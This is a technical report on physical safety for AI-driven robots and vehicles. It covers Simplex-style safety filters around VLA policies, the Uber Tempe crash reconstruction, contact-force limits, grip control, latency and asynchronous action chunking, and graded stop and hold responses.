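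In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tested how such a filter performs with imperfect information, using the VLA model π0.5. Agarwal modelled a robot arm's gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids, and the hazard, an object the arm must not touch, as a sixth. The filter took at most 2.2 ms in 99% of cases, while the model took 343 ms per computation, or 177 ms after Agarwal streamlined it. In simulations, mostly with a moving hazard, the filter cut collisions from 66% of episodes to 27% and raised the share of tasks completed without a collision from 29% to 50%. A physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

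The filter did not prevent every collision. Calculation speed is only one part of response time, and although the filter ran 20 times a second, its tracker measured the hazard's position only four times a second. The filter also did not account for the hazard's speed and left the elbow and upper arm unprotected. When no command satisfied the inequality, it executed the AI's original command, which a safety layer with final authority should instead block. Agarwal describes the reduction in collisions as an experimental result and does not claim a guarantee for moving hazards.

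### Run-time assurance for drones

Aviation engineers call this kind of design run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International describes it in standard F3269, first published in 2017 for drones and later extended to other aircraft. The standard allows a complex function, such as a neural network, to fly the aircraft under a safety monitor that can switch control to a recovery function. Developers must show that the monitor and recovery functions are reliable, which is easier than showing that the neural network is.

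The right moment to switch depends on the recovery manoeuvre. Suppose a drone is flying at 15 m/s straight towards the edge of its permitted airspace, takes 0.2 s to respond and can accelerate horizontally at up to 5 m/s². A drone with rotors can brake to a hover in about 26 m. A fixed-wing drone has to turn away instead, and its turning radius is 45 m, so its monitor has to act about 48 m from the edge.

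### Automatic emergency braking and the Tempe crash

Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar safety layer of this kind. It uses radar, cameras or both to estimate whether the car is about to hit something, usually warns the driver first, and brakes if the driver does not respond. The Volvo that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 came with such a system, but Uber's software deactivated it whenever the car drove itself.

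The NTSB reconstructed what Uber's software did in the last seconds.

| Time before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
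| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The car slowed only gently at the end because Uber allowed hard braking only when it could prevent a crash, not when it could only make one less severe.

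The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully no later than 3.5 s after the first radar detection, or 2.1 s before impact. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian. Police measured the car's full braking at 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in about 21 m from its speed at that moment. If the brakes had taken 0.2 s to engage and then braked fully, the car would have hit her at about 23 km/h instead of 63. But Uber limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up. Even with no suppression, braking within those limits would only have reduced the impact speed to roughly 55 km/h.

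In Volvo's simulation, its own system would have warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and braked 1.4 s before impact. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the system's stated range for pedestrians. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy and a bicycle, a standard car of the same model avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

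Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of braking commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left the factory system on. It also phased out the suppression and let its own system brake to make a crash less severe.

Better AI might have helped even more. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to Uber, its revised software would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Although this is Uber's own figure, it shows the limit of a last-moment safety layer such as emergency braking, which reduces the harm when recognition fails but can't prevent the emergency as good recognition can.

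### Contact with people

Speed-and-separation monitoring is meant to keep robots and people apart, but a robot that hands someone a tool or helps them out of bed has to come within reach. ISO/TS 15066 therefore also sets limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. A robot may press on a hand with up to 140 N, roughly the weight of 14 kg, but on the face with only 65 N. For most parts of the body, the limit for a brief impact is twice the limit for sustained pressure.

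A fast controller can relieve sustained pressure but not the initial impact. Škerlj and Haddadin (2026), in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that the arm's inertia governs the first 10 to 20 ms of a collision, before any control loop can reduce the force. A simple model that treats the body as a spring gives the peak as

F = v·√(m·k)

Here v is the speed at contact, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part. ISO/TS 15066 assigns the chest a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. If the robot arm's moving mass is 10 kg, m is 8 kg, and contact at 0.6 m/s produces a peak force of about 270 N, just under the 280 N limit for a brief impact. At 1 m/s the peak is about 450 N however fast the robot reacts, and only a lower speed, a lighter arm or padding would reduce it.

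After the first peak in contact force, reaction time matters. Many robot arms can detect a collision without a camera or touch-sensitive skin. Their software calculates the torque each joint should need for the planned movement and compares it with the measured torque. A large difference means something is pushing on the arm.

Škerlj and Haddadin checked the estimated contact force 1,000 times a second while driving a robot arm into a rigid surface 30 times, at up to 0.26 m/s. When the estimate passed 15 N, the arm stopped its task and only supported its own weight, so a push could move it. The force fell back in 0.12 s on average, though the first peak was well above 15 N. Standard open-source robot software took 210 ms just to change controllers, compared with 0.01 ms for theirs. They prefer letting a person push the arm away over an emergency stop that locks the brakes and can keep the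 person clamped.

### Fragile objects

Robots can also damage what they hold. In *ManiPhysicsBench*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) ran VLA models in simulation and calculated whether each grip would have crushed or broken the object. Ten publicly available models completed an average of 48% of the tasks with easily damaged objects, but only 13.5% without damage. Nine of the ten never completed the egg task with the egg intact. Training data often records a gripper only as open or closed, and the models closed it almost fully on nearly every object.

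Park and colleagues retrained one model with grip targets suited to each object. Damage-free completions rose from 14% to 25%, but overall completions fell from 71% to 39%. They have not yet checked the damage predictions on physical robots.

According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a person's grip tightens by reflex about 74 ms after an object starts to slip, before any voluntary response. Robotic slip detectors can be faster. In *SlipSense*, Jian, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combined a pressure sensor with a vibration sensor and checked for slipping 240 times a second. Their system detected 76% of slips within 23 ms, including computing time.

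Detection again takes up only part of the response time. *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping* (2026) measured a detection delay of 20 ms and estimated a full response time of about 30 ms. In the working system, data arrived in batches, which raised the total to 100–400 ms. An object in free fall drops 4 mm in 30 ms, 5 cm in 100 ms and 78 cm in 400 ms. A slipping object falls more slowly because the fingers still resist its motion, but a 400 ms response could easily be too late.

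Adjusting the grip can work well. *SAFE* (2026) used sound to detect both slipping and cracking, and compared an adaptive grip with two fixed ones over 46 trials each. The weak fixed grip never broke an object but let some slip, and succeeded in 72% of trials. The strong one did the reverse and succeeded in 61%, while the adaptive grip succeeded in 91%. In *FORTE*, Shang, Seo and colleagues (2025) built soft fingers with air channels that sense force and detect slips within 100 ms. The fingers succeeded in 92% of 310 grasps, and in 98.6% of those with fragile items such as raspberries and potato chips.

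Giving the large model a sense of touch has been less successful so far. *MIM-VLA* (2026) trained a VLA model to use feedback from the gripper's motor. The model held familiar breakable objects without damage in half of the trials. It held a raw egg, which was not in its training data, without damage in 6 of 20 trials. The objects and robots differ too much between these studies for a direct comparison.

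*FORTH* (2026) suggests that a simple limit on force can matter more than a very fast control loop for protecting fragile objects. Its grip controller tightens when an object slips but never exceeds a force ceiling set below the crushing point. It recovered all 160 test grasps without damage, while a constant grip recovered 68. Running the controller 500, 25 or 15 times a second made no difference, but the ceiling cut the damage rate from between 50 and 66% to zero. On a carton, a simpler reflex that ramped up its grip ended at 22 N, while the controller with the ceiling held it at 0.25 N. Even 15 times a second is faster than many large models can decide, so the result doesn't show that a slow model could control the grip alone.

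### Shared sensors, false alarms and conflicting commands

A safety layer cannot brake for something its sensors miss. If it relies on the same camera and neural network as the AI, both can fail together. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that running several copies of the same software does not solve this, because the copies share design faults. Designers usually respond by giving the safety layer different sensors or algorithms, as in the Volvo, whose factory braking had its own. *Synergistic Simplex* applies the architecture to perception as well, so a simpler system can check what a neural network detects.

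This reply is convincing for obstacles straight ahead, because a simple detector can establish that something solid is in the way without identifying it. But the woman in Tempe only began to enter the car's lane about 1.5 s before impact. Braking earlier would have required predicting her path, and a safety layer becomes harder to verify the more it predicts.

False alarms can cause crashes. If a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) brakes at 9 m/s² for no reason, a driver one second behind who takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² will hit it at about 54 km/h. With a two-second gap, the same driver stops about 4 m short. Uber introduced its one-second pause because of false alarms, and the NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a manoeuvre can be technically reasonable in a system under development. But it criticised Uber for combining the pause with a design that did not brake when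 braking could only make a crash less severe, and for leaving too little other protection in place.

Adding a second kind of sensor can reduce false alarms without such a long wait. In tests by Jian and colleagues on familiar objects, simple slip detectors with one sensor responded within a single reading, about 4 ms, but wrongly reported slipping in more than 20% of readings. The trained system with both sensors typically took two readings to respond and was wrong in 1.3% of readings. At 240 readings a second, that is still about three false reports a second on average, though they may come in clusters. A gripper can tolerate an occasional unnecessary squeeze if its force is capped, but a car needs far fewer false alarms before it can safely brake hard on a single report.

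The two controllers can also work against each other. Nesti and colleagues warn that repeatedly switching between them can make a machine unstable. For example, if the simple controller slows a robot near an obstacle and the monitor returns control to the AI as soon as the robot is safe, the AI may speed up again and the robot may jerk back and forth at the edge of the safe region. Engineers usually prevent this by making the monitor wait until the robot is well inside the safe region before switching back, or by blending the two controllers' commands.

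Those remedies settle which system controls the motors, but the AI's plan also has to fit the corrected movement. Gao and colleagues argue that slow planning and fast correction can coexist only if their outputs remain consistent. If a filter pushes an arm aside to avoid a cup, the rest of the AI's action chunk is still based on the original path. Agarwal's system checks every movement in the chunk against the arm's measured position just before carrying it out, which protects the cup but doesn't repair the plan. In the simulations where the hazard moved away and stayed at its new position, the filter lowered task completion by 1 to 7 percentage points. The arm can complete the task reliably only if the AI then plans a new path from where the filter left it.

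## Making the AI itself respond faster

Overrides and stops prevent harm by interrupting the task, and they act only on the few facts that a simple program can check. A safety filter can stop a robot arm from hitting a cup, for example, but it cannot make the arm catch a cup that is rolling off the table. The third approach improves the AI itself, on the view that the best protection is a model quick and skilled enough to handle the event.

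Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 m for every 100 ms it takes to respond. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TIC-VLA*, consider it impractical for mobile robots to pause while a large model reasons when people are moving around them.

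### How a VLA model moves a robot

A VLA model has two main parts. A vision-language model processes the camera images and the written instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, turns the result into movements. In π0.5 and many similar models, the action expert starts from random numbers and refines them over about ten passes until they describe a usable movement.

Running both parts for every small movement would take too long, so the model outputs movements in batches, called action chunks. Robots usually execute only the beginning of a chunk before switching to a newer one. Executing more of each chunk reduces computation and keeps the motion steady, but the later movements are then based on an older image.

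### Waiting or computing on the move

The simplest way to use such a model is to make the robot wait for each computation. The robot takes an image, stands still while the model computes a chunk of movements, executes part of the chunk and stops again. With asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared waiting with two asynchronous modes. In the lazy mode, each computation starts just early enough for the new chunk to be ready when the current one runs out. In the continuous mode, a new computation starts as soon as the last one finishes, and the robot switches to the new chunk each time. In both modes, the robot skips movements at the start of a new chunk whose time has already passed.

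Suppose the robot executes H movements from each chunk, and a computation takes as long as L movements. The average action age, counted in movements, is

waiting or lazy: (H − 1)/2 + L

continuous: (3L − 1)/2

The first movement the robot executes from a chunk is L steps old and the last is L + H − 1 steps old, so the average age is L + (H − 1)/2 steps. The same formula applies to the continuous mode with H = L, because the robot executes only L movements before the next chunk arrives.

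Wen and colleagues mostly used 20 movements a second and an H of 5. At a latency of 100 ms, L is 2. For these values, the table gives the average action age and the longest response time that each schedule implies, which occurs when an event happens just after the robot has taken an image.

| Mode | Average action age | Longest response time | Time spent standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 200 ms | 450 ms | 29% |
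| Lazy | 200 ms | 350 ms | none |
| Continuous | 125 ms | 200 ms | none |

The lazy mode leaves the average action age unchanged but shortens the response time to a surprise, because the robot takes images more often. The continuous mode reduces both, but needs ten computations a second instead of about three. The continuous mode's advantage shrinks as latency grows, and at 250 ms all three modes have an average action age of 350 ms.

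### What latency costs on moving targets

In most robot benchmarks nothing moves unless the robot moves it, so a slow model finishes later but does just as well. Wen and colleagues tested three VLA models (π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2) on simulated tasks with moving targets. A robot arm had to drop a packet of cream cheese into a moving basket, set a bowl on a moving plate, pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet, or open a drawer in a moving cabinet. The targets moved at speeds from almost zero to 0.2 m/s, with 200 runs per condition.

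When the target moved at 0.1 m/s and π0.5 waited for each computation to finish, 100 ms of latency cut the success rate for setting down the bowl from 71.5% to 40.5%. The success rate for picking it up fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the target was almost stationary, even 200 ms of latency changed success rates by no more than a few percentage points.

Latency causes two problems. First, the image goes out of date, which matters most when a task needs precision. For example, the bowl has to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, and the plate moves 2 cm in 200 ms. Second, the pauses slow the arm down. With 200 ms of latency, they cut its average approach speed towards the basket by 34%, so it fell behind.

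Both effects resemble a faster target, and Wen and colleagues turned this into a formula. Success at speed v with latency is roughly the success without latency at speed λ·v, where

λ = 1 + a·(s − s₀)/s₀ + b·I/H

Here s is the average action age with latency and s₀ the average without it. I is the number of steps the robot stands still for every H movements. The constants a and b describe how sensitive a model is, on a given task, to old images and to pauses. When π0.5 waits 100 ms for each chunk, the average age rises from two steps to four and the robot pauses for two steps in every five movements. For setting down the bowl, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32, so λ is about 1.46 and a plate moving at 0.1 m/s is as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 m/s without latency. For opening the drawer, the model is almost insensitive to old images (a is −0.03) but very sensitive to pauses (b is 1.41), so λ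 is about 1.53. The formula's predictions of π0.5's success rate at latencies outside the fitted data had a typical error of 5.7 percentage points.

Computing new actions while the robot moves removes pauses more reliably than it makes up for outdated images. With the basket moving at 0.1 m/s and a latency of 200 ms, switching from waiting to the lazy mode raised success from 48.5% to 81.5% for π0.5 and from 57% to 92% for MolmoAct2, but only from 30% to 32% for GR00T N1.7. In the two bowl tasks, neither asynchronous mode consistently made up for 200 ms of latency. At 50 ms, however, continuous computing placed the bowl more reliably than waiting did with no latency, because its actions were on average 50 ms old instead of 100 ms. At a plate speed of 0.125 m/s, it succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 51.5% for waiting with no latency.

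A small test on a physical arm gave a similar result. With a bowl moving at 0.05 m/s and 267 ms of latency, MolmoAct2 succeeded in two of five runs when it waited and in all five when it computed continuously.

All of these targets are slow. A person walking at 1.6 m/s moves sixteen times as fast as a plate at 0.1 m/s. The three models had also learned from demonstrations with stationary targets, so a model trained on moving objects might do better.

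### Smoother switches, expired movements and smaller models

Switching chunks in mid-motion can make the arm jerk. Each chunk starts from random numbers, so the old one may pass a mug on the left and the new one on the right. Real-time chunking addresses this by treating the movements that the robot will execute during the computation as fixed. The model then fills in the rest of the new chunk so that it continues smoothly from them. In *Same Path, Less Time*, Chen (2026) found that this filling-in multiplied computing time by about 1.8, which would lengthen a 150 ms computation to 270 ms. Other versions train the model beforehand to continue from movements already under way.

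A smooth switch between chunks of movements doesn't make the information behind them any newer. *DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on objects moving at up to 1 m/s and found that real-time chunking made the motion slightly smoother but barely changed the success rate, which was 39.8% with it and 39.7% without. The model takes 226 ms to compute a chunk of 20 movements, which the robot carries out at 25 a second, so about six are out of date when the chunk arrives. When the robot skipped those six, success rose to 47.1%.

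The model is small, with 0.4 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts in training), while many VLA models have 3 to 7 billion. Replacing its image-processing network with a more efficient type cut computation time from 523 to 226 ms and raised the success rate from 28.9% to 47.1%. The best of nine other methods, retrained on the same data, reached 13.6%.

DynamicVLA did much worse in the tests closest to a real surprise, which included unexpected pushes, collisions or sensor noise. It succeeded in only 26.5% of these trials, and the best of the other methods succeeded in 20%. A model trained on moving objects can learn to aim at where an object will be a quarter of a second later, but a push makes that forecast wrong. Faster computing lets the model correct itself sooner, but the low score suggests that the correction often still comes too late.

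The size of the advantage also depends on the set-up. In *RAVEL*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the published DynamicVLA model with its own scheduling method on their own computers and measured 35.5%. Their alternative reached 46.9%. It keeps a queue of movements at different stages of refinement, so the next one due needs only one more pass through the action expert instead of ten. On π0.5, this cut the delay between receiving an image and having the first movement ready from 273 to 93 ms.

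Another way to save time is to reuse earlier computations. *ElegantVLA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a scheduler to recompute everything at delicate moments, such as a grasp, and to reuse stored results while the arm moves steadily. On physical robots, this raised the control rate from 13.8 to 26.3 steps a second and the success rate from 61.7% to 65%. But when the scene appears stable, the scheduler can skip image processing for up to three steps in a row, about 0.1 s at the higher rate, and a sudden event may occur during that time.

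### A slow reasoning model with a fast controller

A model that reasons in words may need several seconds, a delay too long for any of these remedies to fix. Huang and colleagues therefore let a vision-language model reason in the background while a small controller steers the robot ten times a second. The controller receives the current image, the slow model's latest output, how old that output is and how far the robot has travelled since, so it can correct for the robot's movement. If the slow model located a doorway 3 m ahead and the robot has since advanced 2 m, the doorway is now 1 m ahead.

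The controller has to learn to use old information. Huang and colleagues paired each current image from recorded drives with reasoning from 0 to 10 s earlier, so that training resembled the conditions the robot would face. They then trained the controller among simulated pedestrians, again with delays.

In 85 simulated test cases, the full system reached its goal in 55% and hit something in 28%. A version that waited for the reasoning reached its goal in 33% and hit something in 41%. On a four-legged robot with a laptop graphics card, reasoning took 3.4 s and the controller took 86 ms, and the robot completed 85% of 20 trials without anyone stepping in. Longer reasoning delays had little effect on the collision rate in simulation, which supports the idea that a fast controller can react without waiting. But a 28% collision rate is still far from acceptable around people.

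### Two speeds of processing in cars

Wang and colleagues at the developer Hello Robotaxi built SWIFT on the same principle. Its slow part, a world model trained on video to predict how a scene will unfold, runs on its own graphics processor and starts an update every second. Its fast part plans the car's path in about 110 ms, using the latest finished update and current images from all cameras, which a small network encodes in under 20 ms.

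Each forecast from SWIFT's slow part has to remain useful until the next one arrives, so it must cover at least the interval between updates plus the time an update takes. In the driving simulations, that is 1.0 + 0.94 = 1.94 s, and the slow part was trained to look 2 s ahead. SWIFT scored 80.3 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark, which was the best result among the comparable systems considered.

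The 110 ms applies only to hazards the fast part can interpret without help. If something unusual appears just after the world model has taken its snapshot, up to a second passes before the next snapshot, and the result reaches the planner a second after that. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 m in those two seconds. *AutoMoT* (2026), which has a similar split, reports 117 ms per decision when reasoning and planning run together and 37 ms when reasoning runs separately at a lower rate, but the faster decisions rely on older reasoning.

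Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two systems in its robotaxis: a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model for rare scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is clear. Because Waymo's largest models are too big to run in the car, it also trains smaller ones to imitate them.

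Waymo still uses overrides despite the need for speed. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls vision-language models too slow for real-time control and describes a separate validation layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo considers that layer essential, which weakens any argument that a good enough model could replace it.

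Large driving models are getting faster, though. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cut the latency of Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that reasons before it acts, from 717 to 151 ms with almost no loss of accuracy in the predicted path. At 50 km/h, the car then travels 2 m during a computation instead of 10 m. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports 99 ms for an earlier version on the same type of graphics card. The versions and perhaps the settings differ, and both figures cover only inference, not the full response time.

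### Delay combined with poor perception

The robot-arm experiment by Liu and Thapa Magar showed that delay does far more harm when the model's perception is also poor. A 400 ms delay raised the rate of safety violations by 37 percentage points when the camera was rotated by 60°, compared with 3.5 points at the training angle. The experiment covered four camera angles and five delays, with the same 200 starting situations each time.

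To measure how much worse the combination is than its parts, they used the interaction

I = R(E, C) − R(E, 0) − R(0, C) + R(0, 0)

R is the violation rate, E stands for the changed camera angle, C for the delay, and 0 for the normal condition. If the effects of the two problems added up, the interaction I would be zero. In the experiment, it was 58.5 − 21.5 − 8 + 4.5 = 33.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 43. The interaction was already 16.5 points at 60° with a delay of 200 ms, which is close to π0.5's computing time on a consumer graphics card. At 30°, it was small or absent.

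Risks can combine in this way even when the underlying errors simply add up. Suppose a robot arm clears obstacles by less than 2 cm in 5% of episodes and by less than 4 cm in 30%. A rotated camera that reduces the clearance by 2 cm causes a collision in 5% of episodes, and so does a delay that reduces it by 2 cm. Together they reduce it by 4 cm and cause collisions in 30% of episodes, three times the sum of the separate effects. This happens whenever moderate margins are more common than tiny ones, as they are in a system that usually works. When most episodes already end in a collision, a further delay can cause few additional ones.

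The rotated camera also made successive chunks disagree more about the same future movements. But at any one camera angle, the episodes with the most disagreement were not those most harmed by delay, so a failure detector could not rely on disagreement alone.

The experiment used a basic form of asynchronous execution, without real-time chunking or training on delay. Liu and Thapa Magar expect these methods to reduce the interaction but not remove it, because any remaining delay uses up part of the margin. That prediction is untested, and the experiment covered only one kind of visual change.

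### Thinking longer or acting sooner

A longer computation can improve a decision, but it also means the decision is based on older data. Suppose a large model locates an object to within 1 cm after 0.4 s, a small one locates it to within 3 cm after 0.1 s, and neither can predict how the object will move. If the object moves at 2 cm/s, the large model's error is at most 1.8 cm and the small one's is at most 3.2 cm. At 20 cm/s, these limits rise to 9 cm and 5 cm. The small model is the better choice above about 7 cm/s.

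Liu and Thapa Magar argue that risk may first fall and then rise as a robot computes for longer. The safest computing time would depend on how fast the scene changes, how close the hazards are and how much precision the task needs. Their experiment cannot identify that time because it added delay without the better decisions that longer computing might bring.

When Huang and colleagues switched off the reasoning text, the slow model updated four times a second instead of once every two seconds, but success fell from 55% to 40%. Collisions also fell slightly, from 28.2% to 25.9% of cases, a difference of only two collisions in 85 cases. They attribute the drop to the robot doing less and failing more often.

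More reasoning can also make a decision worse. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) compared a driving model that never reasoned in words, one that always did, and one that did so only in complex scenes.

| Reasoning | Average latency | Planning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 402 ms | 73.9% |
| Always | 520 ms | 77.9% |
| Only in complex scenes | 430 ms | 80.1% |

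In one example, full reasoning led the model to report a nonexistent risk and choose a needlessly cautious manoeuvre. Reasoning only in complex scenes avoids some of these errors, but the model must then recognise those scenes quickly. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns that longer reasoning can be dangerous when it delays action, and recommends reasoning at the right time instead of always reasoning more.

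### Success rates and safety

Most of this evidence comes from simulation and counts completed tasks. No one has shown that a faster VLA model injures fewer people. Even the violations that Liu and Thapa Magar counted involve objects and surfaces. Their force threshold is 150 N, above the 140 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows for sustained pressure on a hand, so a robot could exceed the limit for a person without registering a violation.

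Some performance scores can improve when a robot becomes faster but less reliable. Chen made robots carry out their planned movements faster and measured successes per unit of time. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of attempts, taking 10 s for each success and 15 s for each failure. If faster movement cuts the time for a success to 6 s, the score improves even if the failure rate rises from 10% to 27%. That trade-off may be reasonable when a failure means a missed grasp, but it is a bad one when a failure means a broken glass or a trapped finger.

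In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) added a fast controller to a language-based driving model and tested it in a simulator. The original model computed a new command every other time step and repeated the old one in between, while the new system produced a new command every 50 ms. The share of each route that the car completed rose from 37% to 94%, but collisions with other vehicles also rose, from 3.2 to 11.2 per kilometre.

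The controller was new as well as faster, so its speed alone did not cause the extra collisions. When Li and colleagues ran the new controller at the old rate, the car completed 82% of each route and ran 10.4 red lights per kilometre, compared with 6.9 at the full rate. The faster rate therefore helped with some hazards, but the car also got further into traffic that they said the controller had not learned to negotiate safely.

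## Pausing or stopping when the system is unsure

Even the fastest model will encounter scenes it cannot interpret in time, such as a shape in fog that could be a person or a sheet of plastic. Supporters of the fourth approach argue that when the software cannot tell what is happening, slowing down and waiting is usually the least harmful thing the machine can do.

Slowing down helps a lot because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. A 2,000 kg car carries 193 kJ at 50 km/h and 48 kJ at 25 km/h. Waiting also gives the sensors time to collect more data and people nearby time to move.

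A rule to slow down or stop is also easier to test than a rule to do the right thing, because nobody can list every strange scene and the correct response to it. A tester can cover a camera or feed the software contradictory readings, then check whether the car has dropped below a set speed two seconds later. Such tests cover only the kinds of uncertainty the tester thought of.

### Graded responses

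Most doubts do not justify a full stop. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets EU rules for fully automated vehicles, names a temporary cut in top speed as one possible response, alongside stopping and remote intervention. Developers can arrange such responses from mild to drastic. A delivery robot on a pavement might use these:

| Response | What triggers it | What ends it |
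|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The view ahead shortens, or recognition becomes less reliable | Good readings for a second or two |
| Widen the distance | Something nearby may move suddenly, such as a dog | The robot has passed it |
| Look again | Two sensors disagree about an object in the path | The sensors agree from a new angle |
| Hold | The object is still unclear and the robot is running out of room to brake | The path is clear, with some margin |
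| Stop and end the trip | A vital part fails, or a hold lasts too long | A self-check or a person confirms that the cause is gone |
| Leave the path | The stopping place is dangerous and the robot can still reach a better one | The same confirmation as for a stop |

When a system is unsure, looking again works best from a different position. Suppose a detector misses a person in one image out of five. If the misses were independent, it would miss the person in three consecutive images only 0.8% of the time. But images taken from the same spot share the same glare and obstructions, so the real improvement is smaller. Moving the camera half a metre may help more than taking ten more images from the same spot.

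A hold differs from a stop in that the machine may end a hold by itself. For road vehicles, ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), treats a temporary stop as part of normal driving as long as the vehicle remains within its intended operating conditions. A minimal risk manoeuvre automatically brings a vehicle to a minimal risk condition, and once it starts, the automated driving system (ADS) cannot return to normal operation by itself. Under the EU rules, the vehicle may move off again only after its self-checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone.

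Brief glitches should not end a trip. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers automated parking, allows for momentary positioning errors that make a car seem to have left its permitted area. The car may continue as soon as the system confirms that it is inside the area.

A hold also needs separate thresholds for starting and ending, for the same reason that a Simplex monitor waits before it returns control to the AI. Suppose a warehouse robot calculates a doubt score between 0 and 1 and stops when the score passes 0.7. Near a flapping sheet of plastic, the score is 0.72 while the robot drives but falls to 0.6 when it stands still, because the camera images are sharper. With a single threshold, the robot repeatedly stops and restarts, and nobody nearby can tell whether it is safe to walk past. If the robot can restart only after the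 score has stayed below 0.5 for a second, it waits until the plastic settles.

The lower threshold creates the opposite risk, that the score never falls far enough for the robot to move. Developers can let the robot creep forward at a speed that would do little harm, or set a time limit after which it calls a person.

### Minimal risk conditions and manoeuvres for vehicles

SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip. According to ISO, the manoeuvre used to reach this condition should be the safest stop the vehicle can achieve, not the quickest. EU rules set a deceleration target of at most 4 m/s² but allow harder braking after a severe failure. Stopping from 120 km/h at 4 m/s² takes more than 8 s and covers 139 m, so the equipment the manoeuvre relies on has to keep working for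 that long.

The simplest manoeuvre in ISO 23793-1 is the straight stop, in which the car brakes without following the lane. It needs working brakes and enough control to keep the car stable, so it may still be possible when the car can no longer detect the lane. But on a motorway curve with a radius of 1,000 m, a car that travels straight for 139 m ends up almost 10 m from the path it was following, which is more than two lane widths.

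To stop in its lane, the car also has to steer, so it must locate the lane from its markings. Where there are none, it needs a digital map or features such as crash barriers.

Of the ways a car can stop, leaving the lane first requires the most working equipment. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) lists steering, braking, propulsion and the ability to detect and respond to other road users as requirements. The car needs propulsion because the nearest safe place may be several hundred metres away. It also has to find a gap in any lane it crosses. A car with a more serious failure is therefore likely to stop in a more dangerous place.

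Backup power and spare computers help a vehicle stop safely when part of its automated driving system (ADS) fails. If the ADS fails completely, the vehicle may still have a separate function that stops it in its path, which SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends that a car always keep enough power in reserve to stop from its current speed, and that it be able to stay stopped without power.

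These provisions suit component failures better than uncertainty about what the car is detecting. ISO's examples of triggers are a component failure, a risk of leaving the intended operating conditions, and a fallback user who does not respond to a takeover request. ISO 23793-1 does not cover how to detect failures or decide when to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible cases. A car that keeps relabelling an object, as Uber's did in Tempe, may register no failure if its parts are working. Its safety then depends on whether developers made slowing and holding when unsure part of its normal driving.

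### Stop categories for robots

For industrial machines, the electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, which differ in what happens to the motor power.

- In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts power to the motors immediately.
- In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to a controlled halt, and the machine then cuts the power.
- In a category 2 stop, the motors bring the machine to a controlled halt and the power stays on.

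When a robot arm's power is cut, its joints keep turning through inertia, so brakes have to engage at the same time, according to Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction*. Universal Robots' *Glossary* says that each joint then brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path.

Suppose an arm is carrying a glass of water at 0.5 m/s. If a category 0 stop halts it in 0.1 s, the glass travels 2.5 cm and decelerates at 5 m/s². In a glass 7 cm wide, this deceleration raises the water about 1.8 cm at one edge, even before any sloshing, so a nearly full glass spills. The joints may also stop unevenly and tip the glass. The glass falls if the gripper needs power to stay closed and shares the arm's supply.

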